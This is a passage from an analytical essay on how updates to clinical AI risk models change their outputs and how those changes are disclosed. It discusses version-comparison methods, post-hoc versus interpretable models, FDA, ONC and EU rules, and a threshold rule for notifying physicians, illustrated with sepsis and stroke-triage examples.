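Listing the alerts avoids that choice. This table shows the lactate level at which each version raises an alert:

| Age | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.2 | 7.6 |
| 60 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| 70 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| 80 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
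| 90 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The update makes alerts more likely for patients over about 71 and less likely for younger ones. A physician might well object to both effects. A lactate of 1.0 is normal, so the new version would raise alerts for many 90-year-olds with normal lactate. For a 50-year-old with a lactate of 6, which most physicians would find alarming, the predicted risk drops from 52% to 29% and the model no longer raises an alert. Someone who had seen only the explanation for the 80-year-old would be unlikely to guess these effects.

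However, neither table shows why the new weights fit the data better. The hospital may have started admitting frailer old people, or the laboratory may have changed its lactate test. Or the old alerts may have prompted early treatment that made high lactate look less dangerous in the records, which is the feedback effect that Liley and colleagues described. A physician should distrust the lower weight in that last case, but the formula would look the same whatever the cause.

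The subtraction also doesn't show whether 43% is a better estimate than 31%. Only the outcomes of similar patients can show that.

### Describing where two opaque models disagree

Nobody can usefully subtract one neural network from another in this way. Researchers have instead developed methods that treat both models as black boxes and describe in simple terms the cases where they disagree.

*Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (Rida, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) describes the most direct of these, DeltaXplainer, which is designed for models that give yes-or-no answers. It pools the data used to train the two versions, runs both versions on every case, and labels each case "same" or "different" depending on whether the two answers match. It then fits a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, to predict the label. Each path through the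 tree that ends in "different" becomes a rule. For the intensive-care score, one rule might be "age over 75 and lactate between 2.6 and 3.7".

The researchers tested it on electricity prices, types of forest cover and simulated loan applications. They trained a first model on part of the data, altered the rest to imitate dataset shift, and trained a second model on everything. Both models were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. These are the average results for electricity prices when each rule had to cover at least 1% of the training cases:

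| Change to the later data | Number of rules | Cases covered by the rules where the models really disagreed | Disagreements that the rules found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a fixed amount to some inputs | 7.5 | 86% | 82% |
| Shuffling values | 30.3 | 57% | 51% |
| Adding small random errors | 2.0 | 52% | 25% |

The method worked well after an abrupt shift and poorly after subtle changes. Its 95% accuracy after the small random errors is misleading. The figures imply that the two models disagreed on only about 5% of cases, so a single rule saying that they never disagree would have been about as accurate.

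This is discouraging for routine clinical updates, which may change few outputs, as they did in the diabetes study by Bilionis and colleagues. The abrupt shift was also rather artificial. In the loan example, the researchers created it partly by adding a constant to people's ages, so one of the four rules applies to applicants over 109.

*What Changed?* (Nair, Mattetti and colleagues, 2021) summarises each version as a set of rules and compares the two sets, because a list of disagreements doesn't show how either model normally makes its decisions. A small change in the data can produce a very different set of rules even if the model behaves much as before, so the method penalises dropping an old rule. This keeps the old rules in the new set unless they fit the new version badly. The method then pairs each old rule with the most similar new one and highlights the differences. In tests on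 seven datasets, it reliably recovered changes that the researchers had introduced on purpose.

The similarity of two rules can be measured by their wording or by the people they cover. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rules "over 26 with a master's degree" and "under 26 with a master's degree" score 0.63 by wording but 0 by the people they cover. The second measure is the one that matters for patients, so a hospital would need to be careful about which one it used.

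Summarising two models separately can also compound the errors. Suppose each summary matches its own version for 95% of patients, and the two versions disagree about 5% of patients. The summaries could then be wrong about whether the versions agree for up to 10% of patients, twice as many as received a different output.

*Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models* (Haldar, Saha and colleagues, 2023) reduces this problem by fitting two decision trees together, one to each model. The trees share their first questions and diverge only where the models' outputs require it, so a reader can see where the models' reasoning starts to differ. In an example with breast cancer data, one of the disagreements occurred only when one measurement was in the narrow range between 116.05 and 118.85 and another was low. The researchers used 13 public datasets, but they compared different kinds of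 model trained on the same data, not successive versions of one model.

*Understanding Prediction Discrepancies in Machine Learning Classifiers* (Renard, Laugel and Detyniecki, 2021) also compares models trained on the same data. Its method explains disagreements close to a particular case, to help developers choose among models that perform about equally well. This would suit an update in which the vendor changed only the random seed.

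A newer approach, *VERBA* (2025), uses language models to describe in ordinary prose how two models differ. One test compared pairs of models of the same type trained on different sets of blood donor data, which is quite similar to an update. The paper reports that the descriptions remained accurate. Prose is easier to read than a list of rules, but if a fluent description included a difference that doesn't exist, the error would also be harder to spot.

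No published test of these methods appears to have involved clinicians, and Rida and colleagues leave evaluation with human users to future work. The rule-based methods also need named inputs, such as age or lactate. They can't yet explain an update to a system that reads X-rays, because a rule about the brightness of individual pixels would mean nothing to a radiologist.

Rules that describe where two versions differ may be more useful to the people who check an update than to the physician at the bedside. A rule picks out a group of patients whose outputs changed, and the hospital can then count how often the new version was right in that group. The hospital could use this to search systematically for subgroups, such as dialysis patients, in which an otherwise good update does harm. It would have to test each rule on patients whose data it had not used to find the rules, since a rule fitted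 to a few dozen people may reflect chance.

### Whether approximate explanations help or mislead

Hatherley expects bi-factual explanations of opaque models to have the same weakness as other post-hoc explanations. They would approximate the change in a system's reasoning, and a plausible but wrong account could make physicians too confident in a bad output.

Critics have made this case against post-hoc explanations in general. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that such explanations must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly could replace it. Others call the understanding these explanations provide "fool's gold". One study found that explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained models. In other experiments, explanations with no real content raised people's trust about as much as genuine ones. Some explanations also made people more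 inclined to accept a system's output without checking it.

If an explanation can look sensible for an untrained model, one that still looks sensible after an update is poor evidence that the model still works properly. Changed explanations can also shift people's trust when the recommendations stay the same, as in Wang and Yin's experiment.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring 2025; published in the *Hastings Center Report* in 2026) replies to the critics. It accepts that post-hoc explanations are approximations but argues that they can still be useful. Scientific models and idealisations are literally false too, and people still learn from them. Doctors also rely on colleagues' explanations, which may be rationalisations.

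The best evidence Hatherley and colleagues cite is an experiment in which radiologists used an AI system to look for lung lesions on chest X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with the system's output alone. They were also more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues also cite a study in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change if its inputs changed. They call this ability functional understanding.

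Both findings concern a single version, but they have different implications for updates. The radiologists used the heat maps to judge individual outputs. If a new version marks a rib's shadow as a lesion, a radiologist who sees the heat map can reject the output without knowing what the old version's output would have been. Heat maps may therefore prevent some of the harm from an update, even though they don't explain the update.

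Functional understanding, by contrast, can become obsolete after an update. A physician who had used the old intensive-care score would expect an 80-year-old's risk to rise from 31% to 45% if lactate went from 3 to 4. With the new version, the risk rises from 43% to 50%.

Hatherley and colleagues also argue that explanations can help clinicians justify their decisions, especially when combined with information about who built the system, how reliable it is and where it is weak. This seems right, but for a changed output, most of the justification comes from the information about reliability. A heat map adds to that justification if it lets the physician check this patient's case.

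They suggest limiting overconfidence by, for example, making users wait 30 seconds or record their own judgement before seeing the system's recommendation, or by combining several explanations instead of showing one. A vendor comparing versions could do something similar by fitting the rules several times on different samples of patients and reporting only the differences that keep turning up. A difference that appears in only one sample out of ten is probably an artefact of the method.

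The defence of post-hoc explanations rejects the idea that opacity is a single problem with a single solution, so it is compatible with Hatherley's view that these explanations do little about update opacity.

### The case for interpretable models

Rudin proposes using interpretable models in high-stakes settings instead of explaining black boxes. Hatherley tentatively agrees, and suggests that prioritizing interpretable models may often be the best way to deal with update opacity until better remedies exist.

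A hospital using the intensive-care score would know exactly how two versions differ, without relying on an approximation that could mislead staff. Before the update, staff could work out which patients would gain or lose alerts, including kinds of patient the hospital hasn't seen yet. They could also compare the changes with what they know about medicine. For example, they could spot the alerts for 90-year-olds with normal lactate from the formulas, without any outcome data. If two versions of a neural network differed in the same way, the hospital would notice only if it happened to test enough patients of that kind.

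But the score has only two inputs. With 40 inputs, many of them related, the subtraction would produce a long list of small gains and losses, which a physician might find no more helpful than a heat map. Some readable models also become hard to compare after a refit. Nair and colleagues illustrate how rules fitted to slightly different data can have a very different structure. A decision tree that began with lactate might begin with blood pressure after a refit. A physician could follow each tree and still struggle to say how they differ. Developers who want readable updates should therefore keep the structure fixed where they can, or penalise changes to it.

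The main objection is that interpretable models may be less accurate. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, by Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, responds to critics who call a preference for interpretability a "lethal prejudice" because patients could die if doctors used a worse system. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) argues that trust should come from rigorous validation and from studies of a model's effect on shared decisions, rather than from explanations.

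How much accuracy a hospital would lose by using an interpretable model depends on the task. Rudin and others report that interpretable models often do as well as opaque ones, but in Bansal and colleagues' experiment on predicting hospital deaths, the neural network clearly outperformed logistic regression. For scans, a weighted sum of pixels isn't a serious option, although developers can build some constraints into a network to make it easier to follow.

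Hatherley replies that a system's accuracy matters less than the quality of the decisions people make with it. Suppose that out of 100 outputs, an opaque system gets 15 wrong and a readable one gets 17 wrong. If physicians catch 20% of the opaque system's errors, 12 get through. With the readable system, they would have to catch 5 of the 17, or about 29%, to do equally well. That may be realistic just after an update, when physicians who can read the new formula know which alerts to be suspicious of. If the gap were ten errors instead of two, they would have to catch a much larger share. Physicians could also lose the benefit by overruling correct outputs that look odd to them.

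Hatherley acknowledges that experiments are needed to show whether readability improves physicians' judgement by that much. In the meantime, a hospital can fit both kinds of model to its own patients and measure how much accuracy it would lose by choosing the readable one. If the two perform about equally well, the readable model is the better choice for a tool that someone will have to update every year. If the opaque model is clearly more accurate, the hospital would do better to use it and put the effort into checking the patients whose outputs change after an update.

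## What clinicians are told about an update

After a vendor or hospital checks the patients whose outputs changed, someone still has to tell physicians what the check found. The United States and the European Union regulate which updates a vendor may release, but their rules do little to ensure that physicians hear about those updates.

### Planned changes to medical devices in the United States

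The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI systems that count as medical devices before they go on sale. If every retraining required a new review, vendors would have good reason to retrain rarely. The FDA therefore accepts predetermined change control plans, which cover future updates. The current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and releasing them, and their expected effects. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the vendor can then make each planned change without a new submission.

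Suppose the vendor of a sepsis model plans to retrain it every three months on recent patients, using the same inputs. The plan might require each new version to have an AUROC of at least 0.80 and catch at least 75% of sepsis cases in a test. Any version that passes can go live. A change outside the plan, such as using the model for children, could still need a new submission.

*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also covers labelling, the information that accompanies a device. Labelling can reach the hospital department that bought the system, but it is much less likely to reach a physician on a night shift after the third update of the year, unless someone at the hospital turns it into a message.

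### Model cards for tools in health records

Many risk scores come with the software that hospitals use for patient records, and many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review but have been covered by a separate federal rule since January 2025. Developers need certification because hospitals rely on certified records software to take part in some Medicare programmes. To keep that certification, a developer that supplies a predictive tool must show users 31 facts about it, often called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the rule, lists some of them, including who paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it learned from, how well it performs, and how the developer will maintain and monitor it. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that developers must also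 review this information regularly, so in principle the card should describe the current version of the tool.

This requirement is about to end. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, abolished it in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule published on 28 October. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, the audit office of Congress. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) reports that ONC first proposed dropping 34 of its 60 certification criteria. The final rule dropped only 14, but it still removed the model cards.

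ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while caring for patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. In its proposal, quoted by Healthcare Dive, ONC also said that no public evidence showed the cards had improved care, for example by leading hospitals to remove deficient algorithms.

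The lack of evidence is a weak argument for ending the requirement, because it had been in force for only about a year when ONC proposed to end it. Few clinicians probably read the cards, but some commenters on the proposal replied that the main readers were a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams. These teams are also the ones who could compare a new version's card with the old one.

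Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every update. A large hospital group may be able to insist on this, but a small hospital will probably have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

Even a complete and current card would omit the most important information after an update, a comparison of the two versions on the same patients. Nonalgorithmic does not include one in its list of items. A safety team with the cards for both versions could see that accuracy had risen, but not how many outputs had changed.

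### Substantial modification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has special requirements for high-risk systems, meaning those whose purpose makes them important for people's safety or rights. Before selling such a system, the vendor has to complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification", and Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after one. Ferrario and Hatherley summarise how the Act classifies changes. For systems to which these requirements apply, the classification works out as follows:

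| Change to a system already on sale | New conformity assessment? |
|---|---|
| The system's intended purpose changes, for example because the vendor extends it to a new group of patients | Yes |
| The vendor did not plan the change in the original assessment, and it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements | Yes |
| The system continues to learn, and the vendor defined and documented the change in the original assessment | No |
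| The vendor did not plan the change, but it affects neither the purpose nor compliance | No |

The exemption for planned changes works much like an FDA change control plan. The vendor specifies in advance what retraining may alter and how far performance may shift, and the assessment covers those limits. Even a small technical change, such as upgrading a software library, could count as a substantial modification and require review if the vendor had not planned it and it made the system less accurate than the Act requires.

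The Act also requires vendors to monitor their systems after sale and to give information to deployers, which in medicine are usually hospitals. A physician then depends on the hospital to pass it on.

The expert group at the UK medicines regulator also wants vendors to update medical AI transparently. Rotalinti and colleagues write that regulatory systems should support communicating changes as well as detecting them. These include deliberate changes to a decision threshold, which they warn can greatly affect performance and therefore safety.

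### How a permitted update can change what physicians see

Consider a new example, update C, to the sepsis model with the change control plan. The hospital tests both versions on 100 patients, 20 of whom have sepsis:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases caught | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| False alerts | 16 of 80 | 16 of 80 |
| Total alerts | 32 | 32 |
| Correct outputs | 80 | 80 |

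Suppose Update C catches three sepsis cases that the old version missed and misses three that the old version caught. It also removes seven false alerts and adds seven others. The update therefore corrects 10 outputs and introduces 10 new errors, leaving the total numbers of missed cases and false alerts unchanged. Yet nearly a third of the alerts now go to different patients, and the new version is right in only half of the cases where the output changed.

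If the AUROC also stays above 0.80, update C meets every condition in the plan. A vendor that had documented the retraining in advance would not need a new assessment in the EU either. This isn't necessarily a mistake by the regulators, since they have to decide whether a product is safe enough to use, and the new version is as accurate as the one they approved. But physicians who had learned which of the old version's alerts to trust are now worse off, and nobody was required to tell them about the change.

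Vendors and regulators could narrow this gap by making the plan cover changed outputs. For example, a plan might require a new review if an update breaks more than three cases per 100 patients. Update C would need that review, but update A, which broke one case, would not.

### Model cards and update cards

Researchers proposed model cards in 2019 as a way to report how a model performs under different conditions and for different groups, such as people of different ages or skin types. Hatherley discusses them as a possible remedy for update opacity. Other researchers have suggested adding a system's "point of view", such as whether it diagnoses a condition more liberally or more conservatively than the user would.

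A change in how readily a model flags people is worth reporting after an update. The newer version of the tuberculosis product tested in Ho Chi Minh City flagged far more people than the older one at the same threshold. A clinic that knew this could have raised the threshold before sending hundreds of extra people for tests.

But developers often fail to revise a model's card when the model changes. Hatherley therefore proposes update cards, which a developer would issue after each update. They would describe changes in the system's performance, the make-up of its training data, its known biases and limitations, and its point of view. Alternatively, the developer could highlight the changes in the existing card.

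Hatherley doubts that such cards would solve the problem, because they describe a model's general characteristics and not how two versions differ in the way they reach an output for a patient. That is true, but even a card that only listed where the updated model made new errors would have helped the doctor in the readmission example.

A card may also be too general for a more practical reason. The card for update B could report that the new version was right about 14 of the 17 alerts it removed but only one of the eight it added. A physician who reads this should distrust added alerts, but the screen doesn't show whether the old version would have raised the same alert. The figures are useful at the bedside only if the system marks the patients whose outputs differ between versions, or if the card describes those patients by something the physician can see, such as their age.

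Hatherley also points out that if a system changes every other day, nobody could realistically keep its cards up to date. The vendor also has to find out whether the changes were improvements, which is harder than writing the card because it can take thousands of patients with known outcomes. The vendor could reuse one archive of past patients for every version, but the archive would gradually go out of date. For most clinical tools, it would be simpler to collect the small changes and release them together every few months.

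Frequent updates also give physicians a lot to read. Suppose a physician uses ten AI tools and needs two minutes to read the card for each update. Quarterly updates would take 80 minutes a year to read, which seems acceptable, but updates every other day would take about 61 hours. Hatherley worries that the extra information could overload physicians and do more harm than good.

It would be sensible for the hospital's safety team to read every card and for physicians to hear only about the changes that affect their work. The team would then need a way to decide which changes those are.

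### A threshold for disclosure

Ferrario and Hatherley propose a three-step rule for deciding which changes to tell users about. Its main purpose is to identify changes that are permissible but still matter to users. They reject telling users about every change, which would bury the important ones, and also reject telling them about none.

They first separate tolerable changes, which stay within the limits the vendor set in its conformity assessment, from intolerable ones, which exceed those limits. Intolerable changes call for stronger measures than a notice, such as restoring the old version or repeating the assessment.

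The vendor lists the properties that make the system trustworthy in its setting and specifies how to measure each one. The list might include accuracy, resistance to dataset shift, security and how well human oversight works. The vendor then divides the possible measurements into levels of acceptability. In Ferrario and Hatherley's simplest example, accuracy is the only property, and boundaries at 0.68 and 0.90 separate three levels. A system whose accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.91 stays at the top level, but if it falls to 0.89, the system drops to the middle level.

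They prefer distinct levels to a sliding scale so that small fluctuations don't lead to repeated reassessments. This works well in the middle of a level but not at its edge, where a system hovering around 0.90 would keep crossing the boundary.

The last step applies when an update leaves the system at the same level. The vendor calculates how far the new measurements are from those at deployment and informs users if the distance exceeds a threshold. The simplest distance is the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs. If m₁ to mₙ are the measurements and ε is the threshold, the vendor discloses the update when

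|new m₁ − original m₁| + … + |new mₙ − original mₙ| > ε.

Suppose a vendor measures three properties of a sepsis model. To stay at the top level, the model must have an AUROC of at least 0.80 and catch at least 75% of sepsis cases, and at least 40% of its alerts must be correct. The disclosure threshold is 0.05.

| Version | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases caught | Share of alerts that are correct | Distance from version 1 | What the vendor does |
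|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.50 | – | Deploys it |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.03 | Sends no notice |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.08 | Informs users |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.19 | Withholds it or seeks a new assessment |

Version 3 shows why the rule is useful. It has a better AUROC than version 1, raises more accurate alerts and meets every requirement. But it misses 23% of sepsis cases instead of 20%, and a physician who is reassured by the absence of an alert should know that.

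Ferrario and Hatherley accept that there is no general method for choosing which properties to measure or where to set the thresholds. They want vendors to justify these choices case by case and record the reasons. The choices largely determine whether the rule works.

### Choosing the baseline

The rule compares each version with the one the hospital first deployed, so it catches gradual change. If five successive updates each move the measurements by 0.03 in the same direction, the total reaches 0.15, although no single update would have exceeded the threshold.

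But physicians' expectations change as they learn about updates. Suppose they hear about version 3 and adjust to it, and the vendor then releases a version with the same measurements as version 1. Its distance from version 1 is zero, so nobody tells the physicians, even though the system no longer behaves as they have learned to expect. If the vendor instead releases a version with the same measurements as version 3, the rule requires a second notice about a change physicians already know about.

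A better baseline would be the last version the vendor told users about. It would still catch gradual change and would handle both of these cases correctly. Ferrario and Hatherley define their distance for any two versions, so this would be an easy change.

### Choosing what to measure

Overall figures can hide large changes in a small group. Suppose 10% of patients are over 75, and an update lowers accuracy for them by 20 percentage points while leaving it unchanged for everyone else. Overall accuracy drops by only two points (0.02), well below the threshold. If accuracy for patients over 75 is a separate item on the list, it adds another 0.20 and triggers a disclosure.

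However, if a vendor measures accuracy for too many groups, chance alone could trigger a notice for every update. With 50 groups, for example, the distance would be 0.50 if each group's accuracy moved by one percentage point by chance. The vendor could avoid this by using the largest single difference instead of the sum, or by giving more weight to the groups in which mistakes are most dangerous.

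Ferrario and Hatherley also mention that a vendor could weight deteriorations more heavily than improvements. This makes sense for deciding whether a system is still safe, but it's less suitable for deciding what to tell physicians, who also need to hear about improvements. The physician in the readmission example wasn't told about an improvement and kept checking younger patients for no benefit.

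In update C, both versions catch 80% of sepsis cases, and half of the alerts are correct in both. If the AUROC is also the same, the distance is zero, and the rule would not lead to a disclosure however low the threshold. Ferrario and Hatherley suggest that a notice might mention changes in how often a system makes each recommendation, but update C doesn't change the number of alerts.

The rule can catch update C only if the share of changed outputs is itself one of the measured properties. The distance would then be 0.20, four times the threshold. Unlike the other properties, this one depends on both the old and new versions, so the vendor has to keep the old version, or at least its outputs for a fixed set of patients; 10,000 risk estimates take up almost no storage space.

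The vendor would also have to allow for changes from routine retraining. In the diabetes study, up to 7% of outputs flipped between versions, so a 5% threshold would alert users to some refits but not others. That threshold may be fine for a tool that suggests repeat blood tests, but 2% might be too many unannounced changes for a tool that decides where stroke patients go. Nobody appears to have tested which thresholds work in practice, and Ferrario and Hatherley leave this to future research.

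### The stroke-triage case

Ferrario and Hatherley apply their rule to their hypothetical stroke-triage system, which recommends treatment on site, transfer to a specialist centre, or monitoring. Its inputs include CT scans, maps of blood flow in the brain and the time since symptoms began. Physicians have minutes to act on the recommendation and no time to read documentation, so they rely on what they have learned about the system.

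The update that made the model recommend transfer more often for some elderly patients followed a change to the scanners' firmware. The retraining data over-represents scans taken after that change, which alters how much weight the model gives to the blood-flow maps. The pattern of night-time alerts has also changed.

A hospital should not count on staff to notice that a model has changed. Ferrario and Hatherley describe experienced staff noticing the new pattern at night almost immediately, but in the experiment with Civil War portraits, people who were actively looking for a change of model did no better than chance.

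Ferrario and Hatherley propose giving different groups different information about an update. The triage software would show physicians the dated banner about transfer recommendations for patients over 75. One tap would open a summary of which recommendations had changed, for which patients and in which direction. The hospital's governance staff and auditors would have a fuller record, including the validation results.

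Whether the rule would produce this banner depends on what the vendor measures. Suppose the vendor tracks only AUROC and calibration error, and an update raises the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.91 but leaves the calibration error unchanged. The distance is 0.01, so with a threshold of 0.05 no banner appears. If the vendor also tracks how often the system recommends transfer for patients over 75, and that rate rises from 30% to 42%, the distance grows to 0.13 and the banner appears. So the vendor has to decide to measure recommendations by age before it knows that an update will change them.

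In the example, nobody tells the registrar about the change, and a patient who needed the specialist centre stays under observation and gets worse. The value of the banner depends on what the system recommended for this patient, which Ferrario and Hatherley don't say.

One possibility is that the system recommended transfer and the registrar overruled it because the system had rarely recommended transfer for such patients before. A banner saying only that recommendations "may differ" could have made the registrar more likely to overrule it, by making the recommendation seem like a side effect of the update. The other possibility is that the patient was a borderline case for whom the new version wrongly recommended monitoring. The banner might then have prompted a second look, although it mentions transfer and not monitoring.

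To choose correctly in both situations, the registrar would need to know how often the new recommendations were right. The banner could show that 40 out of 50 test patients over 75 whose recommendation had changed to transfer needed a specialist centre. That is about as short as a general warning, and it gives the registrar a reason to follow the new recommendation. If the figure were 10 out of 50, the registrar would have more reason to call a senior colleague, though even a 20% chance of needing a specialist centre may justify a transfer.

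How long the banner stays up also matters. A registrar returning from two weeks' leave needs to see it as much as one who was on duty the day after the update, and so does a registrar arriving from a hospital that still runs the old version. A new user with no expectations needs a description of the current version more than a list of changes. A hospital could meet most of these needs by showing the banner the first few times each person uses the new version.

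The banner could also raise physicians' trust without good reason, as the update message did in the experiment by Pareek and colleagues. A banner with concrete figures seems less likely to do this than one that only announces a new version, but researchers would have to test that.

### Who answers for the error

In the stroke case, the vendor and the hospital each followed their own rules, but neither made sure the registrar knew about the change. The registrar's decision looked reasonable given the information available.

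Before anyone assigns responsibility, the hospital should find out whether the update contributed to the error. If the vendor has kept the old version, someone can run it on the patient's scans in a few minutes. If the old version also recommends monitoring, the update didn't change the recommendation, and the question is the ordinary one of how far a physician should rely on such a system.

If the recommendations differ, it is reasonable to ask who could have known about the change and done something about it. The answer varies with the circumstances:

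| What happened before the error | Who most plausibly answers for the missing information |
|---|---|
| The vendor never compared the two versions for elderly patients | The vendor |
| The vendor found the change but judged it too small to disclose | The vendor, for that judgement |
| The vendor told the hospital, which did not tell the ward | The hospital |
| The registrar saw a clear notice and had time to act on it | The registrar, for how they used it |

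These are moral judgements, and a court might divide liability differently. They rest on the idea that people should be held responsible for what they could have found out and changed. A registrar who has ten minutes and sees only one recommendation can't discover that an update has changed it.

Ferrario and Hatherley want their rule to create a record of who knew what. The vendor discloses an important change, the hospital confirms receipt, and the hospital tells its physicians in a suitable form. A vendor that judges a change to be below the threshold takes documented responsibility for that decision, which reviewers can later examine. This is one of the best features of the proposal, because it puts the burden on the party with the most information. Without such a record, a vendor that never looked for changes could avoid blame more easily than one that looked and misjudged them.

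Ferrario and Hatherley go too far in holding that decisions made after someone acknowledges a disclosure take place under "conditions of appropriate reliance". A registrar who dismisses a banner on a night shift has acknowledged it, but may not have understood it or had the authority to act on it. By Ferrario and Hatherley's own definition, the update would still be opaque to that registrar. If acknowledgement were enough, vendors and hospitals could use banners to pass responsibility to the person with the least power over the system.

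A clinician's acknowledgement of an update notice should count mainly as evidence that they received it. An acknowledgement from a hospital's safety team means more, because the team has time to study the figures and can delay an update. The team still has to turn the information into something the ward can use, such as an instruction to call a senior doctor before keeping certain patients under observation.

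A harmed patient also doesn't prove that releasing the update was wrong. Update A fixed six cases for each one it broke. A vendor that measured this, told its customers and released the update acted well, even though some patients were worse off than with the old version. Those patients may still deserve an explanation, and perhaps compensation. Unless it had another purpose, such as fixing a security flaw, an update like C would be much harder to defend, because it had no net benefit and disrupted what physicians had learned.

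In the United States, the end of the model card requirement will leave hospitals with more of this work. Nonalgorithmic observes that no federal rule will now require developers of predictive tools in health records to monitor how the tools perform after deployment. A hospital that wants a developer to do this monitoring will have to require it in the contract. For updates, the most useful terms would be advance notice, access to the old version for some months, counts of fixed and broken cases by patient group, and the right to postpone a release.

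Nonalgorithmic also recommends that hospitals record how often their staff override a system. It cites a Medicare pilot in which an AI helped decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' reviews raised the approval rate to 84%, reversing more than half of the decisions not to approve. The public learned this only because the government kept records.

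A hospital could also use this kind of record to detect an update that nobody had announced. If registrars overruled 10% of the system's transfer recommendations for patients over 75 in one month and 30% in the next, the hospital would have good reason to ask the vendor what had changed. It could not tell from these figures alone whether the new version or the registrars were wrong, but it could look up what happened to those patients.
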